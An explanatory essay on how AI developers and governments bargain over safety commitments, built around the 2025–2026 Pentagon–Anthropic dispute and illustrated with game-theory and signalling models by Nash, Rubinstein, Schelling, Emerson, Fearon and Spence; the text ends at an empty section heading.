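# How AI developers and governments bargain over safety commitments and judge each other's credibility

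## What developers and governments need from each other

The developers of the most capable AI systems bargain over safety commitments with the governments whose laws apply to them. A safety commitment is a stated promise by either side about how it will test, release, use or restrain AI, whether or not anyone can enforce it. Each side wants things the other has. Governments have contracts, licences and legal powers, while developers have the systems and most of the knowledge of how they behave. The record of this bargaining runs from the voluntary commitments that US companies made to the White House in 2023 to December 2026, when officials met the signatories of a White House accord on AI to set dates for carrying it out. Much of the theory that helps explain this record is older than AI and comes from economics and the study of international conflict.

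A developer and a government can break with each other even when they are mutually dependent, meaning that each would lose something it values if the other stopped cooperating. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2025), announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four developers, including Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models. Eight months later the Pentagon named Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label no American company had received before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). By then the military was using Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning, and Anthropic wanted to keep supplying it, but the two had fallen out over two restrictions on its use.

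### What each side supplies, and how fast the other could replace it

A party that can replace a supplier by next month needs that supplier much less than a party that would have to wait three years, even if both value the supply equally.

| Supplied by | What it is | How quickly the other side could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Procurement: revenue, and a reference that other buyers trust | Revenue quickly, from private customers; the reference slowly |
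| Governments | Export licences for chips and models | No substitute while the company stays under that government's law |
| Governments | Electricity and building permits for data centres | Years; another site needs permits too |
| Governments | Threat intelligence about spies and criminals who target models | Partly within months, from private security firms; the secret part has no other source |
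| Governments | Liability rules, which settle who pays when a model does harm | No substitute; insurance and contracts cover some of the risk |
| Governments | Market access | Quickly for a small country; hardly at all for the United States or the European Union |
| Developers | Capabilities that the state cannot build | Months if a rival has a comparable model; years for a state laboratory |
| Developers | Knowledge of model risks | Partly within months, through outside testing; the developer's own training records have no other source |
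| Developers | Services on classified networks | About seven months in the one observed case |
| Developers | Tax and growth | Soon if one firm leaves and rivals take its customers; very slowly if the industry leaves |

Only the entry for classified services is based on an observed replacement. The others are rough judgements, and a specialist in power permits or liability law might well change some of them.

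In February 2026, Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), and a senior official conceded that replacing it would be massively disruptive. People who spoke to Defense One (2026) that month expected the replacement to take twelve months or longer. In March, Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) gave a longer estimate. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the migration was nearly complete by September. In early October, the Pentagon confirmed that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

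The removal took about seven months from the formal notice, much less than forecast, though the Pentagon had aimed for the end of August. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* estimated that swapping the model would take minutes but retraining staff would take much longer. Claude was also part of the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, which the contractor Palantir runs. According to BBC reporting in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, the Pentagon was still using Claude for intelligence and for operations against Iran until the week before the announcement. None of these accounts measures how well the replacements do the job, so the seven months it took to remove Claude may not have been enough to match it.

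Such forecasts matter to a bargain because they influence how much each side believes the other needs it, compared with how much it needs the other. Anyone at Anthropic who trusted the eighteen-month figure would have overestimated the company's bargaining position.

The contract itself was small for Anthropic. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the company's stock market flotation in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion. That is about four hundred times the contract's ceiling. But Anthropic claims that exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, an estimate no court has assessed. The loss plausibly exceeded the contract's value, since the designation also stops other defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

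Governments depend on developers mainly for the technology and for an understanding of it. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, compares roughly $3.3 billion of US federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private US investment in 2024. Including military research would narrow the gap but could not plausibly close it. Segal adds that the leading laboratories understand their systems better than regulators do, so a sudden advance or a hidden weakness may catch a government unprepared. Developers can also keep that knowledge to themselves. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, cite OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-4's size, training data, hardware and training method.

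Governments supply things that are harder to buy elsewhere. Singh and Reuel cite an International Energy Agency forecast that data centres worldwide will use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, more than double the earlier level, and note that a government could cut a developer off from a state-backed grid or threaten to do so. (Private utilities own much of the US grid, so the federal government's leverage there comes mostly from permits.) A developer can threaten to relocate in return, but it cannot take its data centres with it when it moves its headquarters.

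### The means each side has to help or hurt the other

Singh and Reuel sort these relations into four modes. They define power as the ability of a state or an AI company to influence, constrain or enable what the other does, and they ask who acts and whether the other gains or loses power:

- *State action that reinforces corporate power.* Examples are subsidies, favourable rules, and priority access to chips and energy. Their case is US policy in Donald Trump's second term.
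- *State action that undermines corporate power.* A government can impose audits, fines, antitrust cases and export controls. Their case is the European Union's digital and AI legislation.
- *Corporate action that reinforces state power.* A company can supply military tools, surveillance or economic growth. Their case is the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose models have gone into government services and surveillance systems.
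- *Corporate action that undermines state power.* A company can resist orders, relocate, lobby or keep its models closed. Their case is Meta, whose platforms foreign actors used to interfere in US elections and Russian dissidents used to get round state media.

Within each mode they separate political, economic and technical mechanisms. The scheme usefully corrects the idea that companies and states only ever fight, because the same two parties can be in several modes at once. Its weakness for studying bargaining, which Singh and Reuel acknowledge, is that it covers only the first move and leaves out the countermeasures that follow. In their example, a company that helps a state with surveillance strengthens it at first, but the state may later find that it cannot govern without the company's technology. The Pentagon came to rely on Claude in much the same way, until it decided to accept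 the consequences of ending that reliance.

A more detailed inventory exists for the US government. Its premise is that Washington has no need to take ownership of AI laboratories, because it can gain the control it wants one power at a time, a process that goes by the name of soft nationalization. The levers fall into thirteen groups:

- *Management:* oversight, a role in management, and joint projects.
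- *Operations:* limits on development, on customers, on uses and on computing power.
- *Security:* rules for personnel, for research secrecy, for cybersecurity and for the containment of models.
- *Finance:* shareholdings, and special taxes or caps on profit.

The measures in each group range from mild to severe. Limits on development, for instance, run from a duty to report large training runs, through advance approval and then licensing, to a ban. Oversight might involve officials working permanently inside a laboratory, as US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors do at power plants. A shareholding might be a "golden share", which carries a veto over major decisions.

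All of these levers increase the government's control over a developer. The inventory does not cover the opposite move, which the Pentagon made in March 2026 when it stopped buying from an American developer and required its contractors to do the same in their work for the Pentagon.

### Rivals and rival agencies

A bargain between a developer and a government always involves rival developers too, even when they take no part in the talks. Axios reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had already lifted their ordinary safeguards for the military's unclassified systems while Anthropic was refusing to lift its two restrictions. The Pentagon announced a deal with OpenAI within hours of announcing the designation. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 1 May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies to put their systems on its classified networks.

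For the Pentagon, using several developers was ordinary prudence. In remarks reported by MeriTalk, Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, acknowledged that relying on a single provider for classified networks had been a problem and said the department had invited four developers so that the forces would have a choice. For a developer, however, every rival that accepts looser terms makes it easier for the government to refuse stricter ones. If all the leading developers had insisted on the same two restrictions, the Pentagon could hardly have replaced Claude in seven months.

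A government also contains many bodies with different aims, so a developer that reaches an understanding with one department has not necessarily reached one with another. In September 2026 Michael restated that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, one day after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had spoken publicly about the company, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. In November the Commerce Department was preparing to name Anthropic among more than two dozen "national champions", companies that could get faster export licences, help abroad and federal finance, though the timing could still change, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft*. That same month, the administration was asking an appeals court to leave the Pentagon's designation in place, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge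 DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. These positions can be consistent, because the Commerce Department wants foreign customers to buy American AI, while the Pentagon wants suppliers whose terms don't restrict its operations.

### Three kinds of safety commitment

People use the phrase for undertakings that differ in who must behave well and who can check.

A developer can promise something about its own conduct, but this is hard for a government to check because the conduct takes place inside the company. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the accord's signatories agreed at the meeting of 3 December 2026 that by the end of that month each would have an internal team and an outside auditor checking the safety of its models. They also made a weaker commitment, saying they "will aim to" have an independent board committee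 review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

A developer may instead limit what its customers do. Anthropic's two restrictions barred customers from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that these exceptions concern broad areas of use and leave operational decisions to the military. The Pentagon wanted Claude for "all lawful uses" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*) and argued that a supplier's restrictions could compromise military operations. Both positions have force, because a company is responsible for what it sells and an elected government for how it defends the country. Restrictions like these also require the developer to check on the customer, rather than the reverse, and on a classified network the developer may be unable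 to see what the customer does.

A government may make promises about how it will use its own powers. The phrase "all lawful uses" contains such a promise, because the developer has to trust the government to stay within the law and interpret it fairly. Outsiders can enforce such a promise only through courts, legislatures or elections, all of which are slower than a contract dispute.

A dispute over one kind of credibility is easily mistaken for a dispute over another. A developer's excellent record of testing its own models gives the Pentagon no reason to accept a restriction on targeting software. Similarly, the developer can't treat the current government's lawful conduct as evidence of how the next administration will behave.

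### Players, payoffs and observable acts

In bargaining theory, a *player* is anyone whose choice affects the outcome. A *payoff* is how much a player values an outcome, counting money, safety, reputation and principle. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice. A *type* is a private trait that others must infer, such as whether a developer would give up a contract to keep a restriction. A *signal* is an act or statement that others use to infer a player's type.

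*Accommodation* means moving towards the other side's terms to preserve the relationship, and *assertiveness* means holding to one's own terms, or imposing them, at the risk of ending it. Observers can tell the two apart by what a party does, but tone is a poor guide. A party accommodates when it drops or narrows a term it had demanded, extends a deadline, admits inspectors or keeps supplying during a dispute. It is assertive when it repeats a term after the other side has rejected it, sets a deadline with a penalty, withdraws service, sues or uses a legal power. A party can do both at once. In his statement of 5 March 2026, for example, Amodei announced a court challenge, apologised for the tone of a leaked message and offered to supply Claude at nominal cost during the transition.

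A simple game illustrates these terms. A developer wants a restriction in a contract and a defence ministry does not. Each must choose whether to yield or insist without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs are invented, and each cell lists the developer's first.

| | Ministry yields | Ministry insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer yields** | 5, 5 (a compromise) | 2, 8 |
| **Developer insists** | 8, 2 | 0, 0 (a break) |

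If the developer insists and the ministry yields, neither gains by switching alone, because the developer would fall from 8 to 5 and the ministry from 2 to 0. This is an equilibrium, and so is the reverse, where the ministry insists and the developer yields. The game gives no reason to expect one over the other. In a third equilibrium, each side chooses at random, insisting with a probability of three in five. Each then expects 3.2 whether it insists or yields, so neither gains by switching. Both sides insist in 36 per cent of cases, and the contract breaks, which is the worst result for both.

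Now suppose the ministry has found another supplier, so a break is worth 3 to it instead of 0. Insisting is now its better choice whatever the developer does. It gets 3 rather than 2 if the developer insists, and 8 rather than 5 if the developer yields. The developer still gets nothing from a break, so its best choice is to yield. If the developer has also found other customers and values a break at 3, both insist, and each gets 3 instead of the 5 that a compromise would have given them.

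Parties who need each other can therefore break with each other for at least two reasons. Each may have misjudged what the other would do, or each may have had other options. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which was the case.

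## Theories of who gives way in a bargain, 1950 to 1995

In the simple game of yielding and insisting, either side might give way. Since 1950, economists and political scientists have tried to make more definite predictions. They asked how two parties would divide the gains from a deal, and later why parties sometimes fail to make a deal that would benefit both. They had in mind unions and employers, courting couples, and countries close to war, so their results apply only partly to AI developers and governments.

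### Splitting the gains

Suppose a deal between a developer and a government is worth 100 in total, and each side gets 20 without it. (The payoffs in all the worked examples are illustrative.) Any deal that gives the developer between 20 and 80 leaves neither side worse off than it would be without a deal.

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed a way to pick one deal out of that range. He listed conditions that a settlement between two rational people should meet. They would never settle on a deal if another were better for both. If their positions were identical, they would gain equally. Removing options they would not have chosen would not change their choice. Nash proved that the only rule that meets all these conditions is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal.

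If the developer gets *x*, it gains *x* − 20, and the government gains 80 − *x*. These gains always add up to 60, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. Each side therefore gains 30, and they split the deal 50/50. Whenever the parties can divide the value like money, the same reasoning gives:

developer's share = D + (V − D − G) / 2 = (V + D − G) / 2

Here V is the value of the deal, D is the developer's payoff without a deal and G is the government's. Each side gets its no-deal payoff plus half of the remaining surplus. The split depends only on the difference between D and G. If both sides had 40 without a deal, they would still split 50/50, though each would lose only 10 if talks failed, instead of 30.

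Now let the government threaten to do something that would cut the developer's no-agreement payoff from 20 to −20, such as barring it from other public work. The surplus grows to 100, and half of it is 50. The developer gets −20 + 50, or 30, and the government gets 70. The government has gained 20 from a threat that it never had to carry out. But if carrying it out would also cost the government 40, both sides would have −20 without a deal, and the split would go back to 50/50. A threat improves a party's share only if it would hurt the other side more. (The prospect of binding law can work on a whole industry in this way, which is the starting point of a later model of voluntary agreements.)

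Nash's first paper excluded such cases, because he assumed that neither party could affect the other's well-being without its consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extended the theory to threats. In this version, a party must carry out its threat if the talks fail. Governments and companies can change their minds, so a threat that would also harm the party making it may be worth less than the theory implies.

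The split also depends on each side's alternatives to a deal. If a rival supplier raises the government's no-agreement payoff to 40, the surplus shrinks to 40, and the developer gets 40 in total while the government gets 60.

Two sides can split the surplus equally only if they have something like money to divide. In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack can barter nine objects but have no cash. The best trade by his rule gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5, each measured on his own scale. Safety terms are often closer to barter than to cash, because there is no common unit for comparing what a ban on surveillance is worth to a developer with what a ministry loses by it. Nash also assumed that the two sides bargain equally well and know each other's preferences fully.

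Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proved in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* that a different set of four axioms also leads to a single solution, which is not always Nash's. The two solutions coincide when the parties are dividing money, as in the example. Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, gives a more intuitive reason to expect an equal split: whoever has the bigger share loses more from a breakdown, and so has less reason to be tough.

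### Why patience pays

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled the haggling that Nash had left out. In his model, two parties take turns making offers for as long as they like. Each round of delay reduces the value of a gain to a fraction of what it was, *d1* for party 1 and *d2* for party 2. The closer the fraction is to 1, the more patient the party.

Let *x* be the share that party 1 keeps when it makes the offer, and *y* the share that party 2 keeps when it makes the offer. Party 2 could turn down an offer today, wait a round and get *y*, which is worth *d2* × *y* to it now. Party 1 therefore has to offer it exactly that much, which means that *x* = 1 − *d2* × *y*. By the same reasoning, *y* = 1 − *d1* × *x*. Combining the two equations gives the first proposer's share:

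*x* = (1 − *d2*) / (1 − *d1* × *d2*)

If both fractions are 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.1/0.19, or about 53 per cent. If both are 0.99, it gets just over 50 per cent. The advantage of going first therefore almost disappears when both parties are very patient, and the result approaches Nash's.

Unequal patience makes a much bigger difference. If the developer goes first with a fraction of 0.8 and the government has 0.95, the developer gets 0.05/0.24, or about 21 per cent. If they swap fractions, the developer gets 83 per cent. In the running example, each side collects its 20 for as long as the talks last and they bargain over the other 60. The impatient developer ends up with 32.5, only slightly more than the 30 it was left with under the threat.

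Patience helps a bargainer because an impatient party will accept less now to avoid waiting, and the other side knows this. Impatience in this sense has little to do with temperament. Examples of impatient parties are a start-up that needs a contract to raise its next round of funding, a minister who wants an announcement before an election, and a commander who needs the software for a war already under way.

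In Rubinstein's model there is only one reasonable outcome, and the parties reach it with the first offer. But Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, found that the model can have several equilibria if the payoffs during a dispute depend on what both sides do to each other while it lasts. Developers and governments can do a great deal to each other during a dispute, including withdrawing service and cancelling contracts, so it may not be possible to predict a single split from theory alone.

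### When an alternative is worth having

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, argued that it is often a mistake to treat a party's alternative to a deal as the no-agreement payoff in Nash's formula. In their strategic analysis, an outside option does not affect the deal unless the party would actually leave and take it.

Suppose the government gets 20 while the talks last, could leave for good and get 40 from a rival, and can expect 50 if it stays. The developer can ignore any talk of leaving, because leaving would make the government worse off. The developer has to respond only if the rival is worth more than 50 to the government, and then it needs only to match that amount. The table compares this with the case in which the rival supplies the government during the dispute. In both cases, the developer's no-agreement payoff is 20, and each cell gives the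 developer's share first.

| What the rival is worth to the government | Rival supplies it during the dispute | Government must leave for good |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 45/55 | 50/50 |
| 40 | 40/60 | 50/50 |
| 60 | 30/70 | 40/60 |
| 70 | 25/75 | 30/70 |

A government that already uses several developers is in a better bargaining position, because it can keep using the others while it argues with one. While the Pentagon had only Claude on its classified systems, any alternative there was an outside option. A government can improve its terms with each supplier by adding others, even if it never drops one.

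The experimental evidence for this principle is mixed. Binmore and colleagues tested it in the laboratory and found that it did well compared with the conventional method. But Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, combined outside options with differences in patience, in who moved first and in the risk that the talks would end, and their data largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions. Players without an outside option demanded too much, those with one seemed to expect this, and the players often wasted part of what they could have shared. Behaviour still tended to shift in the predicted direction. The theory therefore predicts the direction in which a new outside option will move a bargain better than it predicts the final outcome.

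### Binding oneself

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) approached the subject through tactics. Its main idea was that a party can sometimes limit its opponent's choices by first limiting its own. Schelling later recalled, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that the idea came to him in graduate school, when he was reading reviews of a book on game theory instead of the book. He then spent five years in negotiations over foreign aid and military matters and kept seeing it in practice.

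In the running example, the government is better off with any deal that gives it more than 20. If the developer could make itself unable to accept less than 70, the government would take the remaining 30 because it would get only 20 without a deal. The developer would have gained 20 by giving up its freedom to compromise. It might try to bind itself by publishing a restriction, writing it into its charter or promising it to staff who would resign if the company dropped it. A government can bind itself with a statute, or with a public ultimatum that a minister could not withdraw without humiliation.

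A party can usually back out of these bonds, but it suffers embarrassment or loses trust. Suppose this harm would reduce the developer's payoff by 10 if it retreated from 70 to 50. It would still end up with 40, compared with 20 from a break, so a government that knew this could wait for it to retreat. The developer would prefer the break only if the harm exceeded 30.

*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) builds a formal model on this idea. In the model, a party's ability to commit comes from what it would lose by conceding and depends on what it has demanded. Bargainers who know each other well agree at once, but the model also has equilibria in which agreement is delayed.

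The danger is that both sides bind themselves. If the government also commits to at least 70, the two demands add up to 140, and each side gets 20. Commitment therefore works best for a party that commits first and makes sure the other side knows. The other side must also believe the commitment, a problem that signalling theory covers.

### Dependence and how a weaker party reduces it

Sociologists reached similar conclusions from a different starting point. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power belongs to a relation between two parties, and objected to calling people or groups powerful without asking over whom. In his account, one party's dependence on another rises with how much it wants what the other can provide, and falls with how easily it can get the same thing elsewhere. He defined a party's power over another as the amount of the other's resistance it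 could overcome, and set this equal to the other's dependence on it.

Two parties who depend heavily and equally on each other can each control much of what the other does, even though neither dominates. Emerson considered unequal dependence unstable because the stronger party is tempted to use its advantage, and the weaker one then tries to escape its dependence.

Emerson counted four ways to restore the balance, because each party's dependence can change through its wants or its alternatives. A developer in the weaker position could decide it wants government work less, or it could find other customers. It could make the government want its work more, which Emerson described as giving the stronger party status. Or it could reduce the government's alternatives, typically through a coalition. Developers could form such a coalition by jointly refusing to accept looser terms, though competition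 law might prevent this.

When the government is the weaker party, it can do much the same. It can scale back its plans for AI, bring in more suppliers, or offer a developer prestige. The planned title of "national champion" may be an example of such an offer. It can also agree on common rules with allied governments, so that a developer has nowhere more lenient to go.

Emerson distinguished all of this from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its own values so that giving in hurts less. A company might persuade itself that a restriction it has just dropped was never important. This would make the concession easier to accept but leave the company just as exposed to the next demand.

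The theory's weakness is that Emerson said only that a party's choice among the four responses depends on the case, so almost any response can be made to fit afterwards. Finding alternatives can also do harm. Morita and Servátka (2014) ran an experiment in which standard theory implied that a seller should invest in an outside option to improve its position. They suspected that the buyer might see this as opportunism and care less about the seller's interests, and their results largely supported this. A developer that courts foreign governments while negotiating at home, or a ministry that invites a supplier's rivals to bid, may therefore become less dependent but also lose some goodwill.

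### Investments that change the balance

A party can also lose bargaining power because it has spent money it can't get back. Economists call it hold-up when the other party uses this to reopen the terms.

Suppose a government wants a version of a model for its classified network. The version costs the developer 30 to build and is worth 70 to the government and nothing to anyone else. The joint gain is 40, so under Nash's rule they agree on a price of 50, which leaves each 20 better off. The developer builds the version, but meanwhile the government finds a stopgap worth 20 and reopens the price. The developer has already spent its 30, and the version is worth 50 more to the government than the stopgap, so they now have 50 to divide. The government offers half of that, 25.

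The developer accepts. It ends up 5 worse off than if it had never started, but refusing would leave it 30 worse off. If it had expected this, it would not have built the version, and each side would have missed a gain of 20. Developers can protect themselves by asking for payment in stages, signing long contracts with penalties or building something that other customers can use.

A government also spends money it can't recover when a ministry retrains its analysts and rewrites its procedures around one model. The developer could then raise its price or tighten its conditions of use. This is a serious argument for the Pentagon's view that a supplier's restrictions could compromise operations, especially if the supplier can reinterpret them later. A developer has an equally serious complaint if a government demands looser terms after the developer has built for it under the original ones.

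Safety work can suffer from a similar problem. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that first decides how much to invest in its AI model's safety and then bargains over fees with the companies that use it. The provider may invest too little because the fees don't fully pay it for the benefits its investment creates. A legal minimum raises safety, but a strict one cuts profits and might drive the provider out of the market. The customers in the paper are private companies, and the analysis leaves out catastrophic risks. A government that bargains over price after the safety work is done could also lead a developer to invest too little.

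In 1971 Raymond Vernon, who studied multinational companies, described a version of hold-up between companies and states that he called the obsolescing bargain. A government that wants a mine offers a foreign company generous terms, because the company has the money and expertise and could go elsewhere. Once the mine is dug, the company can't move it. The risk that justified the generous terms has passed, so the government raises taxes or demands a share of ownership.

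A data centre is in much the same position as a mine, because the developer can't move it. Access to a model is different, because a rival may overtake the model within months and a government does not learn how to build the next version by owning today's. As long as the government wants the next version, the developer keeps much of its bargaining power. Vernon's theory should therefore work better for disputes over sites and electricity than for those over the newest models.

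### Why parties fail to agree

Nash's and Rubinstein's bargainers always reach a deal, so their theories can't explain why bargaining sometimes fails. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states go to war when both sides would be better off agreeing on the likely result in advance and avoiding the harm of fighting.

He showed first that such a deal nearly always exists. Suppose two parties are bargaining over $100 and can fight for it at a cost of $20 each, with an even chance of winning everything. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both should prefer any split between $31/$69 and $69/$31. In general, if one side would win with probability *p*, both sides can accept a deal that gives it a share between *p* minus its own costs and *p* plus the other side's costs, with costs measured as fractions of what is at stake. For a developer and a government, the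 fight might be a lawsuit, a lobbying campaign or a test of who can manage longer without the other.

#### Private information

The range can disappear if both sides are too optimistic. Suppose each expects to win 60 of the 100 by fighting and to lose 5 in the process. Each will then demand at least 55. Their demands add up to at least 110, so no deal can satisfy both, even though a fight would leave them only 90 in total.

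Fearon argued that rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate of how a war would go, so they can disagree only if each knows something the other doesn't. They could share what they know, but each has a reason to mislead. A party will say it would fight if that gets it better terms, so the other side will discount the claim. In July 1914, for example, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's secretary of state had already written that he expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

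Sometimes a party can't prove its strength without weakening its position. Before their war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan knew more about both armies, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe it if it had simply announced how good its forces were. A developer is in a similar position if it knows of a weakness in its rivals' models but could prove it only by revealing its own methods. So is a ministry that has secretly tested a replacement.

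A break can happen even if neither side is overoptimistic. Suppose the government in the original example, which has 20 without a deal, makes a single final offer. It doesn't know whether the developer has 20 or 50 without a deal, but thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the developer has 50. The developer would accept an offer of 50 in either case, which would leave the government with 50. It would accept an offer of 20, or slightly more, only if it has 20 without a deal. The low offer would therefore give the government 80 four times out of five and 20 otherwise, which averages 68. The government does better with the low offer, even though it knows this carries a one-in-five chance of a break. The high offer is better only if the government thinks the developer is more likely than not to have 50 without a deal.

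#### Promises that a party would later want to break

Two sides may reject a deal that both would prefer to a fight, because one of them would later have a reason to break it. The developer in the hold-up case faces this problem if it can see that the government will reopen the price.

The same problem can push a party to fight early. Suppose that a dispute covers three years, with 100 at stake in each. A developer that fights now can expect to secure 60 a year and lose 5 once in the fight, which leaves 175 in all. It knows that the government will have a replacement for it within a year, after which it could expect only about 20 a year. Even if the government offered it the whole 100 this year, it would get only about 140 in total. The government could promise more for the later years, but once it had the replacement it would have no reason to keep that promise, so the developer does better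 to fight now. Fearon explained preventive war in the same way. It is rational because the side whose power is growing can't commit itself not to use its later strength, and a shift in power alone would not be enough to make it rational.

He was writing about countries with no court above them. A developer and its own government do have courts, which should make their promises more credible if judges are willing to review what the government does.

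#### Issues that nobody can divide

Some disputes seem to allow no middle ground, and Fearon gives the example of which prince should sit on the Spanish throne. He found this explanation less convincing than the others because parties can usually pay each other, link issues or take turns. He notes that Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. But even a lottery helps only if the loser will accept the result, which is again a problem of keeping promises.

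The parties could compromise even on a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which looks indivisible, by limiting it to certain weapons, letting it expire after a year or allowing exceptions that both must approve. If they refuse all of these, it is probably because their staff or voters would not accept them, or because they conflict with the parties' principles.

### When accommodation should turn into assertiveness

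These theories lead to a prediction that evidence could contradict. Let L be what a party gets if it yields, H what it gets if it insists and the other side gives way, and N what it gets from a break. If it thinks that the other side will give way with probability *q*, then insisting is worth *q* × H + (1 − *q*) × N. As long as L is greater than N, it should insist when:

*q* > (L − N) / (H − N)

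With L at 40, H at 70 and N at 20, a party should insist only if it is more than 40 per cent sure that the other side will give way. If it finds a new customer or supplier and N rises to 30, it needs to be only 25 per cent sure. If N rises above 40, it should insist even if it expects the talks to break down.

A party should therefore become more assertive soon after its alternatives improve, after it learns that the other side needs it more than it had thought, or after the terms on offer get worse. It may also do so when it expects its position to weaken and doesn't trust the other side's promises. In that case it should act before the other side has found a replacement for it, and ask for things that will last, such as a binding contract or a statute.

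Evidence that a party felt strong has to come from before the break, because inferring it from the fact that the party insisted is circular. Dated supply agreements, revenue figures and internal estimates of how long a replacement would take are better evidence.

The prediction would be wrong if a party kept yielding although it knew it would be better off breaking off talks, or if a party became assertive when its alternatives, the terms on offer and its expectations of the other side had not changed. One such case might only mean that outsiders had misread a private estimate, but several would be hard to explain that way.

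The main rival explanation is that the parties act on principle. A developer may refuse to drop a restriction whatever it is offered, and officials may refuse on democratic grounds to let a private company limit what the armed forces do. The formula can represent such parties by making L very low, but their behaviour should then stay the same when their alternatives change. If a developer kept the same restriction both when the government was its only large customer and when it had many others, principle would explain its conduct better than bargaining power.

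## Theories of when a promise is believed, 1970 to 2026

A threat to walk away, or a promise to test a model before releasing it, changes a bargain only if the other side believes it. Schelling showed what a party can gain by binding itself, but the other side still has to work out whether the bonds are real. From 1970 onwards, political scientists and economists studied how people judge such claims, and since 2023 several researchers have applied their theories to AI. (The numbers in the worked examples are again illustrative.)

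In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. A signal, such as a diplomatic note, gets its meaning from convention, and an honest government and a deceitful one can send it equally easily. An index is behaviour that observers treat as evidence because they think a party with other abilities or intentions could not easily produce it. A developer's announcement that it takes security seriously is a signal, while the number of security engineers it employs is closer to an index. Jervis pointed out that a party can also manipulate indices if it knows which ones others are watching, so the difference in how easily the two can be faked is one of degree. Most later writers call both signals.

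### What words alone can convey

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it or going back on it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can still be informative, but less so as the two sides' interests diverge.

Suppose a developer knows how risky its new model is on a scale from 0 to 100, and a regulator thinks every value equally likely. The regulator wants the strictness of its rules to match the risk, while the developer wants the rules to be 10 points less strict. If the regulator believed exact figures, a developer whose model had a risk of 60 would report 50. The regulator would expect this and stop believing the figures.

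A vaguer statement can still be credible. Suppose the developer says "low" for any risk below 70 and "high" for anything above it. The regulator sets its rules at the middle of the reported range, which is 35 for "low" and 85 for "high". A developer with a risk of exactly 70 would like rules at 60, which is 25 points from either, so it doesn't mind which word it uses. Developers with lower risks prefer 35 and those with higher risks prefer 85, so none has a reason to lie.

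If the developer wanted rules only 2 points less strict than the government did, it could credibly use as many as five categories. If it wanted them 25 or more points less strict, the government could learn nothing from what it said. A government can therefore learn more from a developer's warning about foreign spies, whom both want to stop, than from its assurance that no new rules are needed.

### What a costly act has to cost

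Michael Spence, another economist, studied how employers identify able workers. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), he showed that a degree could reveal ability even if students learned nothing useful, as long as able people found it easier to get one. The same reasoning gives a condition for telling sincere developers from insincere ones:

cost to a sincere party ≤ reward for credibility ≤ cost to an insincere party

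Suppose a developer gains 10 if the government believes it takes safety seriously. A developer that needs another month for testing loses 4 by delaying its release that long, while one that does not need the time loses 12. The first delays, for a net gain of 6. The second would have a net loss of 2, so it releases at once, and the government can tell the two apart by whether they delay.

A policy document that costs each developer 1 doesn't separate them, because both gain 9 by publishing it. The delay also fails to separate them if the reward rises to 15, because the developer that doesn't need the time now gains 3 by waiting. Economists call this pooling, where both types do the same thing and observers can't tell them apart. If the costs of a delay rise in proportion to its length, it would have to last at least a month and a quarter to separate them again, which would cost the sincere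 developer 5. Governments that reward visible caution more generously may therefore force cautious developers to do more to stand out.

Separation can also fail because imitation gets easier. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) models people who show their ability through the quality of their work and can pay for AI help. That help can make imitation easy enough that people of high and low ability produce work of the same quality. The same could happen with safety reports if a developer that had done little testing could use AI to write a convincing one.

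### How far one act should change a belief

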